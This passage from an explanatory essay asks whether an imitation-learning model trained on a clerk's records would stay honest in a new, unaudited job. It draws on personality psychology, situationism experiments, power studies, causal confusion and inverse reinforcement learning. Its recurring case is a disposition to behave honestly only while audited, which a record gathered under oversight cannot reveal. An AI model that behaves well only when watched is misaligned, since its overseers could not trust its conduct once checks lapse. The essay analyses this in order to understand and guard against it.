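An imitator that learned only the averages would treat Ana and Ben as ordinary campers and predict the camp's figures for both, 40 percent when teased and 20 percent when warned. Every prediction would be off by 15 points.

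Suppose the imitators have detailed records of teasing but no records of warnings. Ana's records show that she is one standard deviation more aggressive than the average camper when teased. If her imitator treats that as a general fact about her, it predicts 35 percent for warnings, while Ben's imitator predicts 5 percent. The actual rates are the reverse, so each prediction is off by 30 points, twice the error of a guess made without knowing anything about either child.

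A more careful imitator would use data on other campers to learn how weakly the two responses are correlated. If the correlation across children is .2, it should expect Ana to be only a fifth of a standard deviation above average when warned and Ben a fifth below, so it would predict 23 percent for Ana and 17 percent for Ben. This method would do slightly better than ignoring the teasing records over the whole camp, but it does slightly worse for Ana and Ben, and in any case it gives little information about either of them.

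Records of both situations would solve this problem, but the next unfamiliar encounter would raise a different one. Imagine that a 15-year-old junior counselor tells Ana off, half joking, in front of her friends. This resembles both teasing and a warning. Suppose teasing angers Ana because it humiliates her in front of her equals, and warnings keep her quiet because she is afraid of being sent home. Her response then depends on whether she sees the junior counselor as another child or as someone with the power to send her home. The table doesn't contain that information, but someone who knew how Ana thinks about age and authority could make an informed guess.

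### Keeping traits and adding mechanisms

William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme, who developed Whole Trait Theory, accept most of this account of mechanisms but keep broad traits such as extraversion. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Personality Dynamics* that, in Whole Trait Theory, every trait has a descriptive side and an explanatory side. The descriptive side is Fleeson's distribution of a person's momentary behavior. The explanatory side consists of the goals, beliefs and ways of reading situations that cause the behavior. On this view, an extravert is someone whose mechanisms produce sociable behavior more often than other people's do.

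The theory's central claim is that these mechanisms can account for the broad traits psychologists already measure. Jayawickreme and colleagues cite neural network models by Read and colleagues, which produced the familiar structure of five broad traits from systems for approaching rewards and avoiding threats. Like Mischel and Shoda's simulation, these models show that the explanation is possible.

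The two theories differ over how much people have in common. Jayawickreme and colleagues take the cognitive-affective theory to suggest that it makes little sense to build a science of personality on whole populations, because each person's system is so complex. Whole Trait Theory gives more weight to traits on which everyone can be compared. If most honest clerks are honest through similar mechanisms, a language model imitating one clerk could use its general knowledge of people to fill in much of what that clerk's archive leaves out. But if the mechanisms are highly individual, using that knowledge might produce a plausible clerk who differs from the real one.

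Jayawickreme and colleagues also describe a model by Blum and colleagues that gives if-then profiles a particular mathematical shape. Behavior has a floor and a ceiling, and it rises between them along an S-shaped curve as the situation becomes more extreme. In a simplified version, the probability that a person flees from a threat of strength $t$ is

$$P(\text{flee}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - b)}}$$

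where $b$ is the threat level at which that person is equally likely to flee or stay. Take two people with thresholds of 4 and 6. At a threat of 1, they flee 5 percent and 1 percent of the time, so they look almost alike. At 5, the figures are 73 percent and 27 percent. At 9, they are 99 percent and 95 percent, and the two people look alike again. Personality matters most in the middle range. If the clerk's old job contained only very mild temptations, the archive would barely distinguish this clerk from one who would give in to a moderate one.

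### Predicting one person from that person's past

The camp study showed that profiles recur on average across a group. In *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, Beck and Jackson (2022) tested whether a model fitted to a single person can predict that person's later behavior. They surveyed students at Washington University in St. Louis several times a day, mostly for two weeks. The students reported their current personality and mood, what had happened in the past hour, and how they saw the situation. After dropping people with fewer than 40 surveys or too little variation in their answers, Beck and Jackson had 104 students with an average of 57 surveys each.

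Beck and Jackson took an approach close to behavioral cloning. They used three machine-learning methods to fit separate models to each student. The models were trained on the first three quarters of the student's record to predict whether the student would report loneliness, procrastination or studying in the next survey, about four hours later. Beck and Jackson then tested the models on the last quarter.

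| Outcome | Average accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | .87 | .70 to .76 |
| Procrastination | .82 to .83 | .69 to .70 |
| Studying | .77 to .79 | .63 to .68 |

The ranges cover the three methods. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct, and it makes the models look better than they are. If a student procrastinates in one survey out of ten, a model that always predicts no procrastination is right 90 percent of the time without learning anything about when the student procrastinates. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occasion when the behavior happened than to one when it didn't. A model that always gives the same answer scores .5. An AUC of .70 means the model ranks such a pair correctly 70 percent of the time, which is clearly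 better than chance but much weaker than 87 percent accuracy suggests.

Even these AUC figures may be too high. Beck and Jackson tried six sets of predictors on each student and reported only the best one. If they chose it by its performance on the test surveys, as seems likely, luck would have raised its AUC. Testing on a quarter of 57 surveys leaves only about 14. If a student procrastinated in 3 of those 14, the best of six independent sets of random predictions would have an AUC of about .75 on average. The six real sets of predictors overlapped heavily, which reduces the effect of luck, but with so few test surveys it could still have inflated the results.

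Beck and Jackson conclude that people differ greatly in what precedes their behavior. No predictor was among the five most important for more than 40 percent of the students. Signs of conscientiousness, the trait that psychologists usually link to procrastination, were important for only 10 to 15 percent. Some of this diversity may be due to chance, because models fitted to about 43 surveys with dozens of possible predictors will often select different ones even for people with the same habits. The study didn't compare the personal models with one fitted to everybody, so it can't show how much was gained by modeling each student separately.

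The test surveys also came from the same weeks of college life as the training surveys. A student who procrastinated on the internet one Tuesday had much the same dormitory, courses and friends the next Tuesday. The result is therefore evidence that a person's record can predict that person's behavior in familiar situations modestly better than chance. It doesn't show whether the predictions would still hold after graduation.

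### Which links hold in a different setting

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives better evidence that people differ in how they respond to the situations they perceive. In its laboratory study, 186 students in Germany joined six weekly online discussions in small groups of strangers. The first three meetings were friendly, and the later ones dealt with moral dilemmas. Students repeatedly rated their own current personality and the situation, including how positive it was and how much duty it involved. For 28 of the 40 combinations of a situation rating and a personality rating, a model fitted better when it let the link between the two vary from person to person than when it gave everyone the same link. Most of the exceptions involved threats, romance or deception, and the discussions had very little of these.

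A second study collected 72,211 reports from 1,596 people in everyday life. Models with personal links, which can differ from one person to another, fitted better for every combination. This supports the general idea behind if-then profiles, but it doesn't show that the profiles are stable, since the differences between people could change from month to month. In daily-life research, the estimated stability of personal links over short periods is around .4, similar to the better results from the camp. The links also have little to do with people's average behavior, so an imitator couldn't work them out from trait levels.

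The everyday study also tested whether the links depended on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. They did in 158 of 450 tests, about a third. Whom people were with made the most difference. Links involving how positive or negative a situation seemed were fairly steady across settings, but those involving duty, intellectual demands and how ordinary the situation seemed were much less steady. For example, seeing more duty than usual in a situation went with behaving more conscientiously than usual when people were working, but less conscientiously when they were relaxing.

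These links are for people in general, and the same person rated both the situation and the behavior, so a passing mood could have affected both ratings. Still, they give some reason to doubt that an imitator could learn how a person responds to a psychological feature and apply it anywhere. Some features seem to work roughly that way. But duty, the feature an employer would most want the clerk's imitator to respond to correctly, can have the opposite effect when the activity changes.

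## Whether people's own character holds in situations new to them

If the clerk took over the unaudited budget and began to steal from it, an imitator that also stole would be copying the clerk accurately. So even a perfect imitator would be no more honest in the new job than the clerk, who has never done it. Social psychologists have put ordinary people into situations far outside their experience, and two of these experiments dominate the debate about whether character holds in such situations.

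### Milgram's obedience experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers. They thought they were helping with a study of memory at Yale. Each man drew lots with a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. Both slips had "Teacher" on them, so the volunteer always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

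The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher tested him on word pairs and, for each wrong answer, had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt sample. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter had no power to punish anyone for stopping, and the teachers kept their $4.50 whatever they did.

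All 40 men reached 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26, or 65 percent, continued to 450. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some obeyed while objecting to what they were doing.

Almost nobody had expected this. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 percent of people would go to the end. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram writes that psychiatrists predicted about one in a thousand. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) reports that people Milgram asked about themselves expected to stop at around 150 volts on average, and none expected to go beyond 300. Observers who watched through one-way mirrors and knew every detail of the setup also underestimated how far the men would go.

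These forecasters knew a great deal about how ordinary Americans treat strangers, and the students were still wrong by a factor of about 50. An imitator trained on one of the men's everyday conduct would have had the same kind of evidence. It might well have refused to give the shocks, since the man's record would contain plenty of ordinary decency and no orders to shock anyone. In most cases it would then have imitated him inaccurately by behaving better than he did.

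However, obedience varied enormously across the 23 versions of the experiment Milgram ran, so the 65 percent figure depends heavily on the setup. In one version, two authority figures contradicted each other at 150 volts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants stopped there or one step later. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) describes a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy percent of participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's equivalent version. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reexamined Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. The share of people who would knowingly torture a stranger on request is therefore probably below 65 percent, though still far above 1.2 percent.

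Researchers have also tested obedience in people doing their own jobs. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling arranged for an unknown "doctor" to telephone nurses and order an apparent overdose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade it, but 21 of 22 nurses were ready to comply. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and a chance to consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to comply. Milgram had noted that most participants in his own experiment faced a new situation, with little time to think and nobody to talk to. The clerk would have time to think about the new budget, but might have nobody to consult.

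### The hurried seminarians

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) used a much milder pressure, being in a hurry. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were assigned the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed by, and others were assigned jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that there were a few minutes to spare, that it was time to go, or that the student was already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

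| Hurry | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The number of students in each group can be calculated from the published percentages and averages. The groups are uneven in size because of an error in assigning students to them, and the famous 10 percent is one student out of ten. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

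The experiment is too small to show that thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference, although it is also famous for that finding. Ten of the 19 students whose topic was the parable helped (53 percent), compared with 6 of the 21 with the other topic (29 percent). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a rough 95 percent interval runs from 6 points less helping with the parable to 54 points more. Anthony Greenwald argued in a 1975 comment that the data favored an effect of the parable.

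A far larger project tested a related question, whether time pressure changes how much people cooperate in a game with money. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the combined data from 21 laboratories and 3,596 participants showed no effect. Deciding quickly about money is not much like being late for an appointment, so this is only weak evidence against Darley and Batson.

Hurry had a correlation of −.37 with helping, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in helping among the students. Their type of religiosity did not predict who helped. But religiosity isn't the same as compassion, and nobody measured whether the students who stopped were generally kinder.

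If the rates in the table held for all such students, at least 53 percent of them (63 minus 10) would help when they had time and walk past when they were late. Random assignment supports that inference even though no student faced both conditions. The students' cross-situational consistency could still have been high. The few who would stop even when late might also be the readiest to help in other situations. If so, the students would keep the same rank order in helpfulness even though most of them would walk past the man in the doorway when late. Neither this experiment nor Milgram's can show how consistent the participants were, because each participant faced only one test.

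The students who didn't help also seem to have had different reasons. In interviews afterwards, almost all those who had hurried past recalled that the man might have needed help, but some hadn't realized this while they were near him. Others arrived anxious and upset. Darley and Batson suggest that these students felt torn because they were hurrying to help an experimenter who was counting on them. An imitator could copy a student's concern for strangers perfectly and still walk past if it also copied the student's sense of obligation to the person waiting.

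### The argument against robust character

Gilbert Harman, in 1999, and Doris used experiments like these to argue for situationism, which challenges the common view that people have robust traits. Such traits appear reliably in very different situations, including those that make the behavior difficult. People rely on them to predict how someone will act in unfamiliar circumstances. In Doris's example, anyone who knows that Jim is courageous expects him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if nobody has ever seen him on one.

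The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. If most people had robust traits such as compassion, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving compassionately across a wide range of situations.
2. Experiments don't find this.
3. So most people don't have such traits.

The conclusion is compatible with a few people having reliable virtues or vices. In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) makes an even more cautious claim, that social psychology undermines people's confidence that character traits obviously exist but has not shown that there are none.

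Critics of the second premise reply that a single act is a poor test of a trait, as Epstein had argued in psychology. *Indispensability of Character* (2001) argues that a trait makes an act more likely but not certain. *Moral Character and Social Science Research* (2003) adds that some people can be more honest than others without being perfectly honest. Doris can accept both points, because his standard for a trait requires only that the behavior have a probability markedly above chance. The reply supports the idea that people differ in honesty, but it is little help to the clerk's employer, who could lose the whole budget through one act.

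The experiments are another weak point. Doris opens his paper with one from 1972, in which 14 of 16 people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who found nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the study has had replication problems, although other research on mood and helping shows a similar pattern. *A plague on both your houses* argues that situationists rely on a biased sample of the evidence, and reports that the most troubling effects have replicated poorly.

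Bystanders' behavior looks somewhat better in real emergencies than in the laboratory. The encyclopedia describes a study by Philpot and colleagues (2019) of 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. But on average about 16 bystanders were present, and fewer than 4 of them, or about 23 percent, intervened. A victim could usually count on help from someone but not from any particular bystander, which matters here because an imitator copies a particular person.

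Objections to the first premise concern what character is. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, whose reply the encyclopedia summarizes, argues that people are consistent when their acts fit their own values, goals and plans, even if they look erratic to an observer. Other critics explain the behavior as one virtue outweighing another. On their reading, Milgram's participants cared about the learner but gave too much weight to their duty to the experimenter, and Darley and Batson's students were torn in a similar way.

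Doris answers that a virtuous way of seeing things is worth little if it doesn't show in what people do, and that perception may be no steadier than action, since hurry apparently kept some seminarians from recognizing that the man needed help. The second answer is hard to refute, because if character consists in noticing what matters, being told they were late was enough to disturb it in some students. Still, the critics are right that the same outward failure can come from failing to see the need, from fear or from misplaced loyalty, and that these would lead to different behavior in the next situation.

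Many defenders of virtue accept the conclusion. Plato and Aristotle already thought that virtue was rare, so they would have expected most people to do badly in these experiments. Doris replies that if virtue is rare, it becomes a remote ideal and loses much of its appeal as an account of real people. This defense helps the employer only if the clerk is one of the few virtuous people and the employer has some way to tell.

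### Local and mixed traits

Doris proposes that people have local traits, which are stable over time but confined to narrow kinds of situation. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he says that having a trait means showing the corresponding behavior, in the conditions relevant to the trait, with a probability markedly above chance. He admits that this wording is imprecise, but thinks a general statement can't avoid this, because the right degree of confidence varies with the trait and the person. The relevant conditions for a local trait are nearly the same each time, while those for a robust trait vary widely and include some that discourage the behavior.

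The character traits Doris describes can be very narrow. A person might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a dime, and reliably not help without finding one. *Virtue, Character and Situation* (Webber, 2006) discusses another of Doris's examples, courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. Someone with this trait could be a coward on land, or even at sea with strangers.

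The clerk's honesty could be local in the same way. It might cover all company money, or only invoices under a certain amount that an auditor will later check. An imitator could reproduce the narrower trait perfectly in the old job and then steal from the unaudited budget. The review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Doris never specifies how local the traits are. A man might be honest at work but not at home, or honest only about financial disclosure. Unless the theory specifies this, the employer can't use it to determine where the clerk's honesty stops.

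*Character and Consistency* explains that good behavior is weak evidence of good character in situations where nearly everyone would behave well. It is informative when the situation is so unfavorable to it that something about the person must explain it. A clerk who works under an auditor for five years may face very few situations like that, so the clerk's regular conduct may mostly reflect the job's unchanging conditions.

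Character need not be split into so many pieces. *Character, global and local* argues that the experimental data support local traits only if traits are mere links between stimulus and response. Suppose the clerk stops dubious payments except when the chief executive asks for them in person. The clerk then has two local traits, if traits are links between stimulus and response. But the same behavior could come from two broad inclinations, a wish to protect other people's money and a fear of superiors that is sometimes stronger. Both descriptions fit the behavior, but only the second gives any reason to expect the clerk to guard the new budget when no superior is involved.

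In a less flattering version of this idea, the philosopher Christian Miller holds that most people have mixed traits. These traits operate across many kinds of situation, but they combine good and bad dispositions, so they are neither virtues nor vices. A hypothetical clerk might want to take money whenever it seems safe, and also want to feel like an honest person. This clerk would take nothing in a job overseen by an auditor, but would take amounts that are easy to excuse in a job managing the budget alone. The clerk's character is the same in both jobs, so an imitator that captured it in full would behave well in the first and badly in the second.

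### What power does to people

The new job would also give the clerk power, which may change how people behave even when their opportunities to cheat stay the same. The most famous study of this, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, but it is of little use as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people have raised serious concerns about the experiment and called for its removal from psychology textbooks.

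Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's view of themselves. In their laboratory experiment, they first measured students' moral identity, then had them write about either having power or an ordinary day. Each student then took up to 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance in a lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed the same pattern. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and people with a weak one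 less alert.

This suggests that power could make a conscientious clerk more careful. But the students had only written about power and were competing for a small prize. None of them was given authority and then observed over time.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could raise their own pay by choosing options that shrank the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second experiment, with 240 participants, tracked leaders' decisions over time. More honest leaders abused their position less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

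The two studies therefore disagree about whether good character protects people, perhaps because one measured moral identity and the other honesty. Bendahan's result is more relevant to the clerk, since the leaders actually controlled other people's money. It also means that the clerk's good conduct in the first month with the budget might not predict their conduct in the second year. But laboratory leaders hold power briefly, over small sums, and have no career or reputation to lose. Neither study shows how years of real authority would affect a particular person.

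### Asking the clerk

Asking the clerk what would happen may not give the employer a reliable answer. The people who told Milgram they would stop early were, as a group, far too optimistic, though nobody knows which of them were wrong because they didn't take part in the experiment. Learning about such experiments may not help much either. *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error* (Pietromonaco and Nisbett, 1982) found that people who had read about the hurried seminarians generalized only weakly from the result when predicting who would help in similar situations.

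Doris advises people to rely less on their character and more on staying out of dangerous situations. If a colleague invites a married person to dinner after a long flirtation, the safe choice is to decline rather than go and trust in one's own fidelity. A prudent clerk might likewise refuse sole control of the budget and ask for a second signature. Such choices may account for much of the clerk's good record, because they keep the clerk away from temptation. The imitator may never get the chance to make them if the company simply puts it in the new job.

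There may also be no fact about what the clerk would do. Harman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's view that people are free to act differently from how they acted before, and suggests that how someone would have acted in other circumstances is perhaps indeterminate. He thinks it more reasonable to believe in traits that are regularities in what people actually do than in traits that also cover what they would do in other circumstances. On that view, the clerk is honest in the sense of having acted honestly for five years, which doesn't imply anything about what the clerk would do with the budget.

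Even someone who rejects Sartre's view of freedom can doubt that there is a settled answer. "Sole control of an unaudited budget" describes many different situations. The first temptation might be a small overpayment in the first week or a large bribe in the third year, and the clerk might be comfortable or in debt by then. Milgram's participants reached 450 volts in steps of 15, and a disagreement between two experimenters was enough to stop them. The same clerk could turn out honest under one sequence of events and corrupt under another. If so, an imitator could copy at most a set of probabilities, and an archive with no examples of the clerk handling unaudited money gives very little information about those probabilities.

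## What a record of behavior leaves undetermined

Even if there is a settled fact about how the clerk would handle the unaudited budget, an imitator may not learn it from the archive, because many policies fit the archive equally well and training produces only one of them.

The training score for behavioral cloning depends only on the probabilities a policy gives in recorded situations. Take two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

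$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi'(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every recorded situation } s.$$

They get exactly the same score, even if they disagree about every other situation.

A small example shows how many such policies there are. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe each purchase request, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible requests, and the clerk either approves or queries each one. An archive of 1,000 different requests leaves out 1,047,576, and every possible pattern of approvals and queries across those gets the same score.

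When several policies fit the same record, the one a network learns depends on its design, its random starting values, the training procedure and whatever it learned earlier. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that nobody can guarantee in advance how a learned model will perform beyond its training data without further assumptions.

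A preference for simple rules is not enough to determine which rule produced the recorded behavior. It favors the honest rule, "reject improper requests," over the longer "reject improper requests if an auditor will check them." But "reject whatever the auditor would reject" is about as short as the honest rule and fits an audited archive just as well.

### Ten unaudited decisions

The clerk might be honest, or honest only when audited. If all 1,000 decisions in the archive were audited and honest, both hypotheses predict every one of them. An employer who thought the two equally likely before reading the archive should still think so afterward, and a million more audited decisions wouldn't help distinguish them.

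Now add ten decisions that the clerk knew nobody would check, all of them honest too. Assume that a clerk who is honest only when audited would steal on 30 percent of such occasions. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the whole record is under the two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{honest when audited})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{honest})} = 1^{1000} \times 0.7^{10} \approx .03$$

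The record now favors "honest" by about 35 to 1. If the employer started with even odds, the probability that the clerk is honest only when audited falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. All the evidence comes from ten decisions, about 1 percent of the record.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the thief steals on 30 percent of unaudited occasions. A more patient thief, who steals on 3 percent of them, would act honestly on ten in a row 74 percent of the time. The ratio would reach the same .03 only after about 117 honest unaudited decisions. A thief waiting for a sum worth losing the job over would act honestly in every small unaudited decision, so the ratio would stay at 1 however many were recorded.

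Behavioral cloning gives the ten decisions no special weight, although they are the ones the employer most needs the network to get right. The honest policy's total training score on those ten is 3.57 higher than the other policy's. A network could gain as much by improving its score on the 1,000 routine decisions by an average of .0036 each. A large network may achieve both gains, but it can't distinguish the ten decisions from the rest unless the archive shows that they were unaudited.

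### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

An imitator can learn the wrong rule even when the archive contains everything the person used to decide. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns to drive from images of the windshield and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together, so the network can predict braking well from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that brakes only in response to it won't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the sight of the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

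Giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. For the video game Pong, de Haan and his coauthors trained one network on ordinary images and another on images that also displayed the player's previous action. The second network predicted the expert's moves more accurately in recordings it hadn't seen, but it scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, in which Wang and colleagues compared networks with and without information about the car's past path.

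| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so their past path predicts their next action very well. Trained networks are normally tested on recordings held back from training. A person was driving in those recordings too, so a network that relies on the past path scores well. This reliance causes trouble when the network itself drives, because the past path is then its own and its mistakes feed back into its inputs.

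The clerk's archive could contain a misleading cue like the brake light. If the clerk marks a request "on hold" before writing to ask about it, the rule "query whatever is on hold" fits the archive almost perfectly. An imitator that learned this rule would query nothing, because nobody marks the requests in its inbox "on hold".

De Haan and his coauthors use experiments to identify the real causes. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that contains only those causes. To do this, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree, or let the candidates act and see which does best. Both methods add information that the original record lacks. In two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the real causes. Asking the expert also helped in those tasks, but it didn't work for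 Atari games.

Later methods need less new information but assume more. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone but assumes that the previous action is the misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need to control only each run's starting state, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a real cause. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the network toward what mattered by using records of where the demonstrator looked.

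Robotics researchers still struggle with this problem. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often hurts robot imitators, so it supplies only a few key frames from the past. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes the same failures, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use. The fixes work best when someone already suspects a particular correlate, which is hard with a clerk's archive because it has thousands of possible correlates.

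### What the clerk knew and the archive omits

A record of someone's behavior sometimes leaves out what caused it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator trained on the expert's games doesn't know where the prize is, and since the expert opened each box half the time, it picks one at random.

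That much is unavoidable, but the next step is worse. In every recorded game, the box that the expert opened contained the prize. If the imitator treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, then as soon as it picks box 1, it predicts with certainty that box 1 has the prize:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{choice} = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{choice} = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

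The first expression gives the probability after seeing an informed expert choose box 1. The second, which contains $do$, gives the probability after someone sets the choice to 1 without knowing where the prize is. The imitator should use the second for its own actions, but ordinary prediction uses the first.

The clerk's imitator makes the same mistake when it trusts a supplier because it approved that supplier earlier. The clerk might have made phone calls to check on a supplier before approving it, which the imitator can't do.

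Ortega and his coauthors propose training the imitator to treat its own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about what the expert would have known beforehand. The imitator could still learn from the results of its actions, such as a missing delivery. This training removes the false confidence, but it doesn't supply the information from the telephone call. The problem disappears if the imitator sees everything the expert saw, or if its other observations reveal the missing fact.

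Hidden information can also create misleading correlations. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a compass and the expert's steering, so an imitator that can't observe the wind may learn to steer by the compass. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers such cases in one framework that separates hidden factors the expert could see from those nobody could. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that an imitator can infer something about the factors the expert could see from the interaction history. For example, a supplier's evasive replies might reveal part of what the clerk would have learned by telephone.

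Another approach is to change what the demonstrator knows. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing maze games while they could see only their immediate surroundings, but gave the network trained on these recordings the full image. Because the players had to explore, their recordings showed how to find a way through an unfamiliar maze. After training on 200 levels, networks that imitated these players did better on new levels than networks that imitated fully informed ones. The same was true of a real robot inserting pegs into holes.

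Their theorem explains why. It puts an upper limit on how far an imitator falls short on new tasks, and one term in that limit is proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much information about the particular task went into the demonstrator's choices and $m$ is the number of tasks in the record. Halving the information therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. An employer could apply this by having the clerk get information about suppliers only by email, so that the archive includes the questions and answers.

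But the theorem covers only new tasks from the same pool as the recorded ones. If every task in the pool had an auditor, the theorem guarantees nothing about the unaudited budget.

### Goals and mistakes

A different strategy, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the clerk's goal from the archive and build a system that pursues it. A goal such as protecting the company's money should apply to construction contracts as well as printer paper, but habits learned from printer paper may not carry over to contracts.

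Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior can't identify a goal without assumptions about how the person errs. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns those values into a policy, with all the person's biases and mistakes included:

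$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always return $\pi$. This remains true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The clerk's conduct, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| Goal | How the clerk acts on it |
|---|---|
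| Protect the company's money | Competently, with some mistakes |
| Waste the company's money | By choosing what serves the goal worst |
| None | From fixed habit |
| Do exactly what the clerk in fact does | Perfectly |

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three, though most people would dismiss them at once. The second is the first with both parts reversed, so describing it takes only a few more symbols. The last two are probably simpler than the first, because a realistic account of a person's goals must also specify when and how the person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it.

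These descriptions all imply the same behavior in situations the archive covers, so a system that only copies the clerk doesn't need to choose among them there. The choice matters when a system has to extend the clerk's behavior to new situations or improve on it. For example, the clerk may have approved six inflated invoices from a cousin's firm. If the clerk approved them by mistake because he or she trusted a relative, a system that pursues the clerk's goal should reject such invoices. If helping the cousin was part of the goal, the same system should send the cousin some of the new budget.

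People make such judgments all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err, which they call normative assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between goals and behavior from tasks in which the goal is already known. An employer might ask many clerks to pursue assigned goals in a simulated office, then use the results to interpret the real archive. This would work only if people make similar mistakes in the simulation and in the real office.

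Even someone who knows exactly how a person plans can't fully recover the reward function from behavior in one environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that two reward functions produce the same behavior if they differ by

$$\Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $\Phi$ is any value attached to situations, $s'$ is the next situation and $\beta$ is how much a reward one step later counts. In effect, the person receives a bonus in each situation and pays the expected value of the next bonus in advance. Over a long sequence, the payments cancel except for the first bonus, which no action can change. In a new job, actions may lead to different situations, so the payments may no longer cancel and the two reward functions may call for different behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more encouraging result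 from 2022. If the record covers environments in which actions have sufficiently different consequences, what it reveals about the reward is enough to transfer to new environments, even though it doesn't identify the reward completely.

### Dispositions that never show

An employee's five years without theft are evidence against a tendency to steal only to the extent that the tendency would have led to theft in those years. If an auditor would have prevented any theft, the clean record is equally likely with or without the tendency (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives the employer no evidence either way.

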